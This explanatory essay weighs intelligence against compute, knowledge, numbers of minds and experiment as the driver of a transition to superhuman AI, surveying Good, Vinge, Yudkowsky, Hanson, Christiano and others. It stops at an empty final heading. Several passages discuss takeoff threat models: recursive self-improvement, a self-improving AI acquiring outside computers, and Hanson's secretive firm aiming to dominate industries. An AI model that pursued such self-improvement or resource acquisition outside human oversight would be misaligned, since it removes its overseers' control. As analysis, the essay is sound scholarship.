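# Is Intelligence the Critical Factor in the Transition to Superhuman AI?

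## What the claim says and what competes with it

The transition to superhuman AI is the period, if it comes, in which machines go from surpassing people at some intellectual tasks to surpassing them at practically all. Researchers disagree about what would set its pace. Some have long argued that the most important factor is general intelligence, the capacity to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, rather than skill or knowledge in one. Minds make the chips, libraries and laboratories, so on this view a change in the quality of minds changes the rate of all other progress. Others emphasize computing power ("compute"), accumulated knowledge, the number of minds at work and how well they cooperate, or the slow process of testing ideas in the physical world.

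If the supply of chips limits progress, the transition to superhuman AI can go no faster than factories can make them, and governments can see it coming by counting chips. If better thinking can substitute for more chips, the transition could happen quickly, inside a few companies, on machines they already own.

### From Good to the Singularity Institute

The usual starting point is I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so by definition the machine could design a better machine than any person could. Its successor could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". But the definition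 doesn't specify how much better each successor would be, or how long it would take to build.

Good also thought that a machine as intelligent as a person would be close to an ultraintelligent one. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the ordinary way. Good granted that such a machine would be a waste of money, but replied that if someone could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two.

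Good (1962) described the same idea earlier, in terms of animal intelligence, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and adding a small percentage to that cost would be enough for "the baby Newton and better". People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, at which stage science would advance far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

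Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named four routes to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a point past which existing models of the world stop working.

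Vinge's treatment of hardware is a little awkward. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers. He said that the three computer-based routes depend in large part on hardware, and in a reprint of the essay he added that the biological route does too, indirectly. Yet he also called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. To separate the effect of faster hardware from that of a better mind, he distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

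Vinge's example of a sped-up dog vividly illustrates one gap that speed does not close, but it is weak evidence because it leaves open whether a similar gap lies above humans. Vinge also used speed to explain why progress would accelerate. He argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out possibilities in their heads, and that new minds would run those simulations faster still.

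The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, firmly favored the quality of intelligence over its speed. Its introductory essay, reposted as *What is the Singularity?* (2010), first presents the case for speed. A million-to-one speed-up, which the physics of computer chips appears to allow, would fit a year of thought into 31 seconds and the time from Socrates to the present into less than 22 hours. The essay then ranks speed below "better intelligence or smarter minds", but concedes that better minds are much harder to discuss, since anyone can compare a neuron's speed with a transistor's. Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, said more bluntly that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He argues more fully that minds matter more than the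 tools they make.

### Level or enhancement

Two different claims are mixed together in these texts, and they call for different evidence.

On the level reading, the transition depends on machines reaching a certain level of general intelligence. Progress continues at its ordinary rate until machines can take over their own design, and then the pace changes. Good's 1965 definition is a clear example. *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the subject posted online for criticism, sets a narrower requirement, a machine that surpasses human skill at designing AI. The Singularity Institute's essay states explicitly that one mind well beyond the human range would be enough, even without great speed or repeated self-improvement. Anyone who holds this view should expect a threshold, where a system just below it might earn a great deal of money and still leave the pace of research roughly unchanged.

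On the enhancement reading, the critical factor is intelligence enhancement, meaning any increase in the thinking ability of the minds doing the work, whatever level they start from. In a short 2007 talk, Yudkowsky imagined people with brain-computer interfaces designing the next generation of interfaces, whose users then design a third. "If you can improve intelligence even a little, the process accelerates," he said. This reading sets no minimum level of intelligence to reach. An upgraded human counts as fully as a machine, and so does a modest AI assistant that makes a researcher somewhat better at the job.

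A loop of this kind does not have to accelerate. If each generation of interface makes its designers 10% faster, but the next one is 10% harder to design, the intervals between generations never shorten. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledged that every improvement makes an AI better at finding more, but that researchers use up the easiest improvements first. They still expected the rate of improvement to be high. Economists have since modeled these opposing effects.

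Both readings often appear in the same author's work. Good's main story has a threshold, but in 1962 he also considered the possibility that machines would hit a ceiling and remain merely very useful, with a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. If one did, he wrote, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women, and these geniuses might then remove the ceiling on machines. Yudkowsky's 2007 talk describes a tipping point, but he compares it to a pen balanced on its end, which falls at the slightest tilt, so it is less like a threshold than the term suggests.

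In practice, the readings differ in the growth curve they imply. A commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* objected that people have not designed computers on their own for decades. The commenter argued that humans and machines already design them together, with the machines' share rising gradually, and that this gives a different growth curve from one in which computers reach human level and suddenly take off. The objection counts only against the level reading. On the enhancement reading, the early part of the loop should be a long partnership in which the machines' share rises.

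### How a language model is made and run

Good and Vinge wrote about machines that did not exist, but the argument today is mostly about large language models. The rival explanations are hard to follow without knowing how developers build and use these models.

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a short word or part of a word). In pretraining, a program runs the model over trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it was not trained on. Nobody enters facts or grammar by hand; training encodes them in the parameters because they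 help with prediction.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Because the model is training on its own output, often long written-out reasoning, this stage depends less on human writing.

Inference means running the trained model. The parameters stay fixed while the model produces a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A user can use more computation for inference by letting the model reason longer or by running many copies in parallel.

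Compute therefore has three uses. Training compute builds the model, inference compute runs it, and experiment compute goes on the trial runs in which researchers find out whether an idea works before they commit to a full-size run. All three draw on the same chips. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and inference at about two. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

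6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The same number of operations spent on inference would produce 30 trillion tokens. If the training run took 100 days, the same chips could then run roughly 350,000 copies for the next 100 days, each generating ten tokens a second. The true figure would be lower, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. But the order of magnitude explains why people who think about AI progress care so much about copies, since a company that can train such a model can also run many copies of it at once.

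### The rivals

**Compute.** On this view, machines get better mainly because they have more operations to work with, and clever methods tend to turn up once the hardware makes them practical. A related, older view is the school Yudkowsky (2007) labelled "Accelerating Change", which in its strong version holds that technology follows smooth and typically exponential curves. The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry on the Singularity names Ray Kurzweil as the school's main representative, with a date of 2045. If compute is the critical factor, chip supply governs the speed of a transition. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops according to what AI improves: software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, the time it takes to train a new model, and the production loop has the longest, because it requires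 building new factories. The compute view would be most clearly wrong if there were a software intelligence explosion, driven by better algorithms with the stock of chips held fixed.

The knowledge view is that much of what looks like human intelligence may be stored information that each generation inherits and adds to. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gulf in understanding and technology between modern people and chimpanzees is in an important sense a "zero-to-one difference", one that cannot happen a second time. He bases this on symbolic language and cumulative innovation. In AI, the counterpart of inherited culture is training data. Good (1965) distinguished storing knowledge from recalling it. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime and noted that a machine could store that many without much difficulty, but he thought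 the hard part was recalling the right one readily. People who hold the knowledge view expect steady progress that slows when new data runs short.

**The number and organisation of minds.** Societies can solve harder problems without anyone becoming cleverer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that humanity can do this by creating more people, bringing more of the existing population into productive work, or improving the tools of collaboration, as the scientific journal and the patent system did. The EA Forum's entry on superintelligence lists a collective form alongside superior quality and superior speed. This is the most awkward rival for the intelligence view because AI minds are so easy to copy. If 350,000 copies of a merely competent researcher transform a field, the choice between crediting their competence and crediting their number is arbitrary. Progress would speed up abruptly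 once a usable model existed, and its pace would then depend on how well the copies divided their work.

**Physical experiment.** Thinking harder does not make a clinical trial finish sooner or tell an engineer how an alloy will age. On this view, the time that physical experiments take sets the pace, so a transition would be fast in mathematics and slow in medicine. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 essay warned that some scientific problems might hold up even a very high-quality artificial intelligence for a very long time. Its example, psychical research (the study of telepathy and the like), now looks weak, but the warning does not depend on it. AI research is unusual because its experiments mostly run on computers, so a shortage of experiments there is largely a shortage of compute.

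| If this is decisive | Expected pace of a transition | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Level of general intelligence | Ordinary progress, then a sharp change at a threshold | Failure to reach the level |
| Intelligence enhancement | Acceleration from the first improvement, with no special point | Each improvement being harder to find than the last |
| Compute | As fast as chip supply and spending grow | Factories, energy, money |
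| Knowledge | Gradual and cumulative | Lack of new data |
| Number and organisation of minds | A jump when copying becomes cheap | Poor coordination, duplicated work |
| Physical experiment | Uneven, fast in some fields and slow in others | The duration of tests |

### Three senses of "critical"

People who disagree about which factor is critical often aren't contradicting each other, because "critical" can mean three things. A factor can be necessary, meaning the work can't happen without it. It can be the scarcest, meaning the people doing the work run out of it first. Or it can be the most productive at the margin, meaning a little more of it speeds up the work more than a little more of anything else. For example, an AI company can't train anything without electricity, but a company that already has more than it needs gains nothing by buying more.

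The input in shortest supply may also not be the one where extra spending helps most. A company whose researchers queue for chips may still gain more per dollar from someone who can halve the computing each experiment needs than from buying more chips. If ingenuity could not replace chips at all, that person's work would be worth nothing and only more chips would help. Researchers can try to measure how far thinking can substitute for computing.

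Several of the older statements are easier to reconcile in these terms. When Vinge tied his routes to hardware, he was saying that hardware is necessary. Yudkowsky and colleagues were talking about shortage. They reported that the predominant view in the AI field in 2010 was that software was the bottleneck, and added that by the time the software arrived there might be a glut of hardware to run many fast copies. The Singularity Institute's judgement that speed is unimportant compared with better thinking is closest to a claim about the margin. It is the hardest of the three to test because chips can be counted and priced, but intelligence has no agreed unit. Nobody can say what 1% more intelligence would be, so comparing it with 1% more compute requires a stand-in, such as a test score or the salary of a better researcher.

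## The argument that minds matter more than tools, and objections to its idea of intelligence

Yudkowsky has argued in several places since 2007, mostly in informal prose, that minds matter more than tools. His argument begins with where tools come from, so it does not need a unit for measuring intelligence at the start. It can be reduced to four premises.

1. Technology is a product of minds. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay from 2007, Yudkowsky calls early humans "squishy things". They had no claws, armor or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. They had no hammers or mines either, until they made some. People who object that intelligence is no match for a gun talk, he writes, "as if guns had grown on trees".

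2. Intelligence means everything that separates human brains from animal brains, and book learning is only a small part of it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares spell this out in *Isn’t intelligence overrated?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are comparing humans with mice, so an orator's power to move a crowd counts as intelligence, and so does a soldier's aim.

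3. Intelligence can regenerate knowledge and machines, but knowledge and machines can't regenerate intelligence. Yudkowsky doesn't put it in these words, though the argument needs it. People whose ancestors had never seen steel worked out how to make it, whereas a steelworks with nobody to run or design it makes nothing.

4. Intelligence can improve intelligence. A stronger arm is little help in designing a still stronger arm, but a better mind should be some help in designing better minds. In his 2007 talk, Yudkowsky said that using technology to improve the source of technology "closes the loop".

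The first and third premises show that minds are necessary, which few people dispute. They don't establish how long minds would take to regenerate their tools. If every factory and library vanished tomorrow, people could presumably rebuild them, but this might take generations.

History also poses a small difficulty for the argument that minds matter more than tools. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people with essentially the same brains made all the technological progress on record, and he concludes that more sophisticated technology has not required much larger brains. If so, differences in brains can't explain why people reached the Moon in 1969 rather than 1069. Knowledge, tools and the number of people changed between those dates.

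So the argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts it in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, a post on the blog Bet On It, because smarter creatures show no clear tendency to raise their own intelligence. That is true, but it is weak evidence, because none of those creatures could edit its own brain. Yudkowsky notes that farming, science and computers all brought benefits, but nobody could use those benefits to make their neurons faster. An AI or its developers, by contrast, can change its code.

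### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tries to turn the fourth premise into a question about quantities. "Returns on cognitive reinvestment" are what minds gain by using their thinking to improve their ability to think. The investment can be more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Each yields cognitive labour, or thinking work, which can then go into making minds larger, faster or better designed. It is an open question whether each round of improvement yields enough cognitive labour to make the next round bigger.

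Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Suppose that each improvement to a mind leads in the same way to k further improvements of the same size. The total gain from one initial improvement is then

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is 0.5, this adds up to 2, and if k is 0.9, it adds up to 10. In both cases the rounds shrink toward zero. If k is 1.1, the total has no limit, and the fiftieth round is more than a hundred times as large as the first.

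Yudkowsky sketches three cases. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1, perhaps because results grow only with the logarithm of the work. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work would produce an improvement of 6 units, and adding those 6 to the original million would raise the next result by less than three millionths of a unit. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an intelligence explosion, k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky defends this third case, mainly with evidence from human evolution.

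The length of a round matters as much as the return on it. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky makes the same point by comparing an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded hourly for a year, the second returns about 6,300-fold. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to work on its software first, and to buy or rent existing computers long before it waits for new chip factories.

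Compute is therefore part of the theory from the start. Yudkowsky also argues that hardware and algorithms raise each other's value. Paying $1 million to make every process 1% better is a bad deal for a $10 million company but a good one for a $1 billion company, and a better algorithm is likewise worth more on a bigger computer. He thinks adding a vast amount of hardware might be enough to push an AI from k below 1 to k above 1.

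Still, he expected algorithms to matter more, and one of his examples is chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, was rated around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth as many operations per second, though Deep Blue's custom chess chips make the comparison rough. In 2013 he called attempts to predict AI from hardware trends alone "entirely pointless". By 2025 he and Soares were less dismissive. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another part of the supplement, they grant that adding hardware will sometimes be a straightforward way to get smarter AI, "if the last decade is any indication".

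Yudkowsky never accepted that the hardware trend runs by itself. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's Law continuing on the same curve even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligence would keep the curve going. Yudkowsky thinks this has the causes backwards. Because engineers produce Moore's Law, faster engineers should produce a faster one. If computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers themselves run on the computers, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe that figure, since physical limits would intervene, but he does believe the curve would bend upwards. It is hard to see why it wouldn't, unless chips became harder to improve just as fast as the researchers sped up.

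### Is the conclusion true by definition?

The argument is weakest in its second premise, which defines intelligence very broadly. If intelligence means whatever allows a mind to get results, then it is the critical factor in getting results by definition, and the claim gives no reason to expect one future over another.

Dwarkesh Patel describes running into this problem in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, and the person he was talking to asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power. He thinks power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you, and that training AI to be good at tasks like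 coding brings little of either. One reader replied that an AI with the right training could combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with a politician's feel for people. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what developers can build, which a definition of intelligence cannot establish.

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the pseudonymous blogger XiXiDu proposed testing whether the word "intelligence" adds anything to a sentence by deleting it. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology", which is just as informative. A commenter compared the word to "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast is informative, since it might have won because of a head start. Saying that a general won because he is intelligent likewise rules out that he won only because he had the bigger army.

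But another commenter asked how anyone would know whether a general was skilled or just lucky. One in sixteen ordinary generals would win four evenly matched battles in a row by luck. The first commenter put the chance that a general with this record is skilled at 93%, assuming even odds beforehand. If only one general in a hundred is good enough to win every time, however, the same four victories leave that chance at about 14%. Evidence of ability that doesn't depend on the victories would help, such as how the general does at chess and war games, or his grades at military academy.

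Yudkowsky knew that his usual definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", was a weak point. Optimization means steering the future towards preferred outcomes. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because an engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which also designs things but takes far longer. The definition isn't empty, because it measures results against the resources used, so someone who wins only by using a hundred times as many computers doesn't count as smarter. But he admits that it corresponds poorly to most of what can be observed in history, and suggests that for discussing an intelligence explosion it may be better to think of intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains".

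What the argument needs is a measure that someone can take before the achievement it is supposed to explain. The best candidate is prediction. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares define an intelligence as anything that does the work of intelligence, which sounds thoroughly circular. However, they then divide the work into prediction and steering, and prediction has an objective score: the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose the sky is blue on 80% of days. A forecaster who always gives blue an 80% chance has an average score of

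0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A forecaster who says 95% averages −0.64, and one who says 100% scores minus infinity on the first grey day. Nobody can improve their expected score by sounding more certain than they are. A language model's pretraining loss is the same score with the sign reversed, so developers already measure AI this way, on text about almost every subject.

Steering has no such score, because success depends on the mind's goal. Learning might be measured instead. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging how general a mind is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. A tester could give two systems the same examples from an unfamiliar field and the same amount of computing, and see which one does better.

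A measure of this kind would make the claim testable. If the claim is true, then among research teams with the same chips, library and budget for experiments, those whose members (human or machine) scored higher beforehand should make faster progress. For intelligence to be the most productive factor at the margin, a small gain in the score would also have to speed up progress more than a small gain in chips.

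### Hanson's objection: thousands of small insights

Hanson disputes the idea that there is one thing to improve. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" is slang for very fast self-improvement). Hanson opened by imagining UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

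Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed something like it in 1962. Engelbart's team developed computer tools partly to develop better ones. In 1968 they showed a thousand professionals the first computer mouse most people had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. He argues that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

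On this view, ability is mostly an accumulation of many small pieces, so no single breakthrough can improve all of it. Hanson later described the scenario he doubts, in which a small team finds one big innovation in AI architecture and applies it to its own system, in a passage that Muehlhauser reposted as *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a 2023 podcast with Richard Hanania, he added that firms are already superintelligences of a sort and improve only slowly.

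Yudkowsky's answer in the debate was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A mouse like Engelbart's makes a programmer somewhat quicker at using a computer but doesn't change the programmer's brain. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

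Engelbart's story is good evidence against the idea that a small team could succeed with one clever trick. It is weaker evidence against a company succeeding by running hundreds of thousands of copies of a model, because the copies might supply the thousands of small insights needed. In that case, the number of minds would explain part of the success. The small size of the steps doesn't settle much either. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection improved human brains through single mutations and random recombination, without foresight. The main disagreement is about how quickly an AI project could find the small insights without the rest of the world's help.

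### Does general intelligence exist?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for his early work on digital money, doubts that there is any general intelligence to build. The modern economy runs on extreme specialization, and computers have taken over human thinking one operation at a time, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each operation had its own period of explosive growth. A century ago, mental arithmetic was one of the main signs of intelligence. Machines now do it far better, and hardly anyone is bothered. Szabo argues that even if someone built a general intelligence, specialized machines would soundly beat it in the marketplace.

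Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a mature theory of generality, but they argue that it comes in degrees and that people can recognize it anyway. Deep Blue could play only chess. With some changes, the methods behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, went on to break records in chess and do well at Atari video games. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the route to each shop, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get anywhere and could even help design another town's streets.

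So far the market is evidence against Szabo's view, since companies train one large language model and sell it for programming, translation and legal drafting. His point still holds for narrow tasks with a cheap solution. A calculator, for example, does sums for a tiny fraction of what a language model costs.

Another objection is that generality is all-or-nothing, and that humans already have all of it. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a theorem that any mind at the human level can think any thinkable thought. The idea is inspired by the computer science principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that someone who can't learn linear algebra could still, with endless paper and patience, simulate by hand a machine that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann, yet that person still wouldn't understand linear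 algebra. An immortal mouse would meet the same standard. Yudkowsky admits that human powers of abstraction seem sufficient for every future technology that people can now imagine, but this concedes little, because people can hardly imagine a technology that they are unable to grasp.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, objected in 2017 that intelligence depends on its situation. He argued that a mind works well with the body, surroundings and culture that shaped it, so a better brain alone wouldn't get very far. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* recounts that Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees, which are much like people but less intelligent and have no comparable control over the future. The comparison shows that brains matter, but not how much of the human lead comes from brains rather than the situation.

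Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a point close to Chollet's: people can achieve their goals in only a narrow range of places, and almost all human plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same two places to argue the opposite, because people have flown faster than a peregrine falcon and dived deeper than a sperm whale inside metal shells of their own design. Both are right, since a person alone in the ocean would drown but a society with enough engineers can build submarines. An AI would start with much of that society's engineering in its training data, so Chollet's objection is weaker for a machine that inherits human culture than for one that has to begin alone.

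### Strange intelligence and the single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence exists and comes in degrees, but they reject ranking all minds on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A great many goals and environments are possible, and there is no correct way to weigh them against each other. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula gives a very different result.

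They call AI "strange intelligence" because it is likely to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and to combine real insight with errors that few people would make. For example, changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Critics took this to mean that the programs understand nothing, but later experiments suggested that the programs are responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. On this account, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to establish whether a system has general intelligence.

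This matters for the intelligence explosion because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is an ordering of intelligence to put on the vertical axis of the graph. The same problem affects the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky quotes in posing his question. The thesis says that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, but "equal" has no meaning here without a common unit.

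Vinding objects more specifically to the usual scale, which places the village idiot and Einstein close together and future AI far above both. In chess, a beginner has a rating of around 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and a perfect player would score perhaps 3,600. By these figures, the gap between the beginner and the champion is more than three times the gap between the champion and perfection. The example is a fair warning against assuming that people are all much alike in ability. However, skill at chess has a ceiling because every position has a best possible move, and nobody knows whether skill at research has a ceiling close to the best human level.

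One defense of measuring intelligence with a single number is that different abilities go together. A participant in a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten compares intelligence to strength, which is a useful concept because different measures of strength correlate. The comparison works reasonably well for people, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that a correlation within one species doesn't carry over to very different kinds of minds, such as AI systems.

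Yudkowsky and Soares give up the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale but keep their conclusion. They write that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between AI and humans. This reply is reasonable, but it supports a claim about where AI could end up and offers little evidence about how fast it would get there.

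An argument about speed could use a narrower measure, the amount of AI research a system completes with a given stock of chips, but this would no longer measure general intelligence. A strange intelligence might write code far better than any person and still choose its experiments badly, which would limit the pace of research unless people chose the experiments instead. The single threshold that Good imagined would become several, one for each skill the research needs.

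## Evidence from other primates and from human cultures

The idea that a modest improvement in minds could lead to an enormous change in results relies heavily on comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains (Yudkowsky says four), and their lineages separated only about six million years ago. Chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites, while people have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon.

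Brain size can't fully explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In BrainFacts' *Brain Evolution*, the anthropologist Chet Sherwood points out that a person with a bigger brain isn't necessarily better at language or at understanding other people's minds. The correlation between brain size and IQ is about 0.3, so size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in scores. Some people have a developmental disorder that leaves them with a brain no bigger than a chimpanzee's. They have deficits but still far outperform chimpanzees, so the organisation of the brain must matter too. But people also have language, much larger populations and the knowledge of earlier generations. The lesson for AI depends on how much of the gap each of these explains.

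### What Yudkowsky infers from the growth of the brain

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways for the brain to process information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if *Australopithecus*, an ape-like relative of early humans, had needed only a bigger brain, modern humans would probably have evolved much sooner. Even with the better algorithms, brains grew only about fourfold over five million years, not a hundredfold. He takes this as evidence against any theory in which each small gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

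His next argument concerns the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, brains should shrink and leave more energy for the immune system or the muscles. Instead they grew, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total.

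Yudkowsky also argues that improvements didn't become drastically harder to find. By his dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. A mutation that increases its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N this takes about

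2 ln(N) / s generations.

A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and would take 875 generations to do so. If the advantage fell to 0.3%, the chance would be 0.6% and the time 8,750 generations. Human evolution would have slowed sharply, but the fossils don't show a slowdown.

However, the calculation is about reproductive success, not thinking. Yudkowsky notes that if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in offspring. He also thinks natural selection probably acted increasingly on brains, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from more selection rather than easier improvements.

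His argument from the lack of competitors is less convincing. If returns were shrinking, he writes, other species should have had time to nearly catch up with humans, and none has. But Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, disappeared only about 40,000 years ago, so perhaps there were close competitors and our ancestors outlived them.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, that evolution was not aimed at producing technology. For most of their history, the ancestors of chimpanzees and humans gained little from being better at science or at accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes to a chimpanzee made it much better at both. Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, who benefit very little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if their group benefits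 a lot. Once these abilities began to bring an advantage, they improved quickly.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful machines from the start. Christiano argues that they will pick up the easy improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily. He does not dispute that the human leap was sudden, but he denies that it reveals something special about intelligence, since one would expect a leap in a trait that had long been under little selection pressure.

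Yudkowsky answered in a 2021 discussion posted on the EA Forum that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. He argued that a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and that although none of our ancestors had practised these, brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be able to learn all three. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so he concluded that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind must make a great many subjects accessible at once. He agreed that the curve of progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality. But he called Christiano's expectation of smooth progress an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and AI development doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth.

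In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AIs. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticizing them. Ngo also suspects that nobody would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing an example of it.

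He describes one way in which steady improvement can produce a sudden change. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average the first failure comes at learner number

1 / (1 − p).

At 90% accuracy that is the tenth learner, at 95% the twentieth and at 99% the hundredth. Going from 90% to 99% is a modest improvement in one mental ability, but it makes a skill last ten times as long, which gives people far more time to add to it. So although Christiano's reply weakens the inference from the human leap to a leap in AI, steady work by developers could still produce uneven results.

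### Knowing how without knowing why

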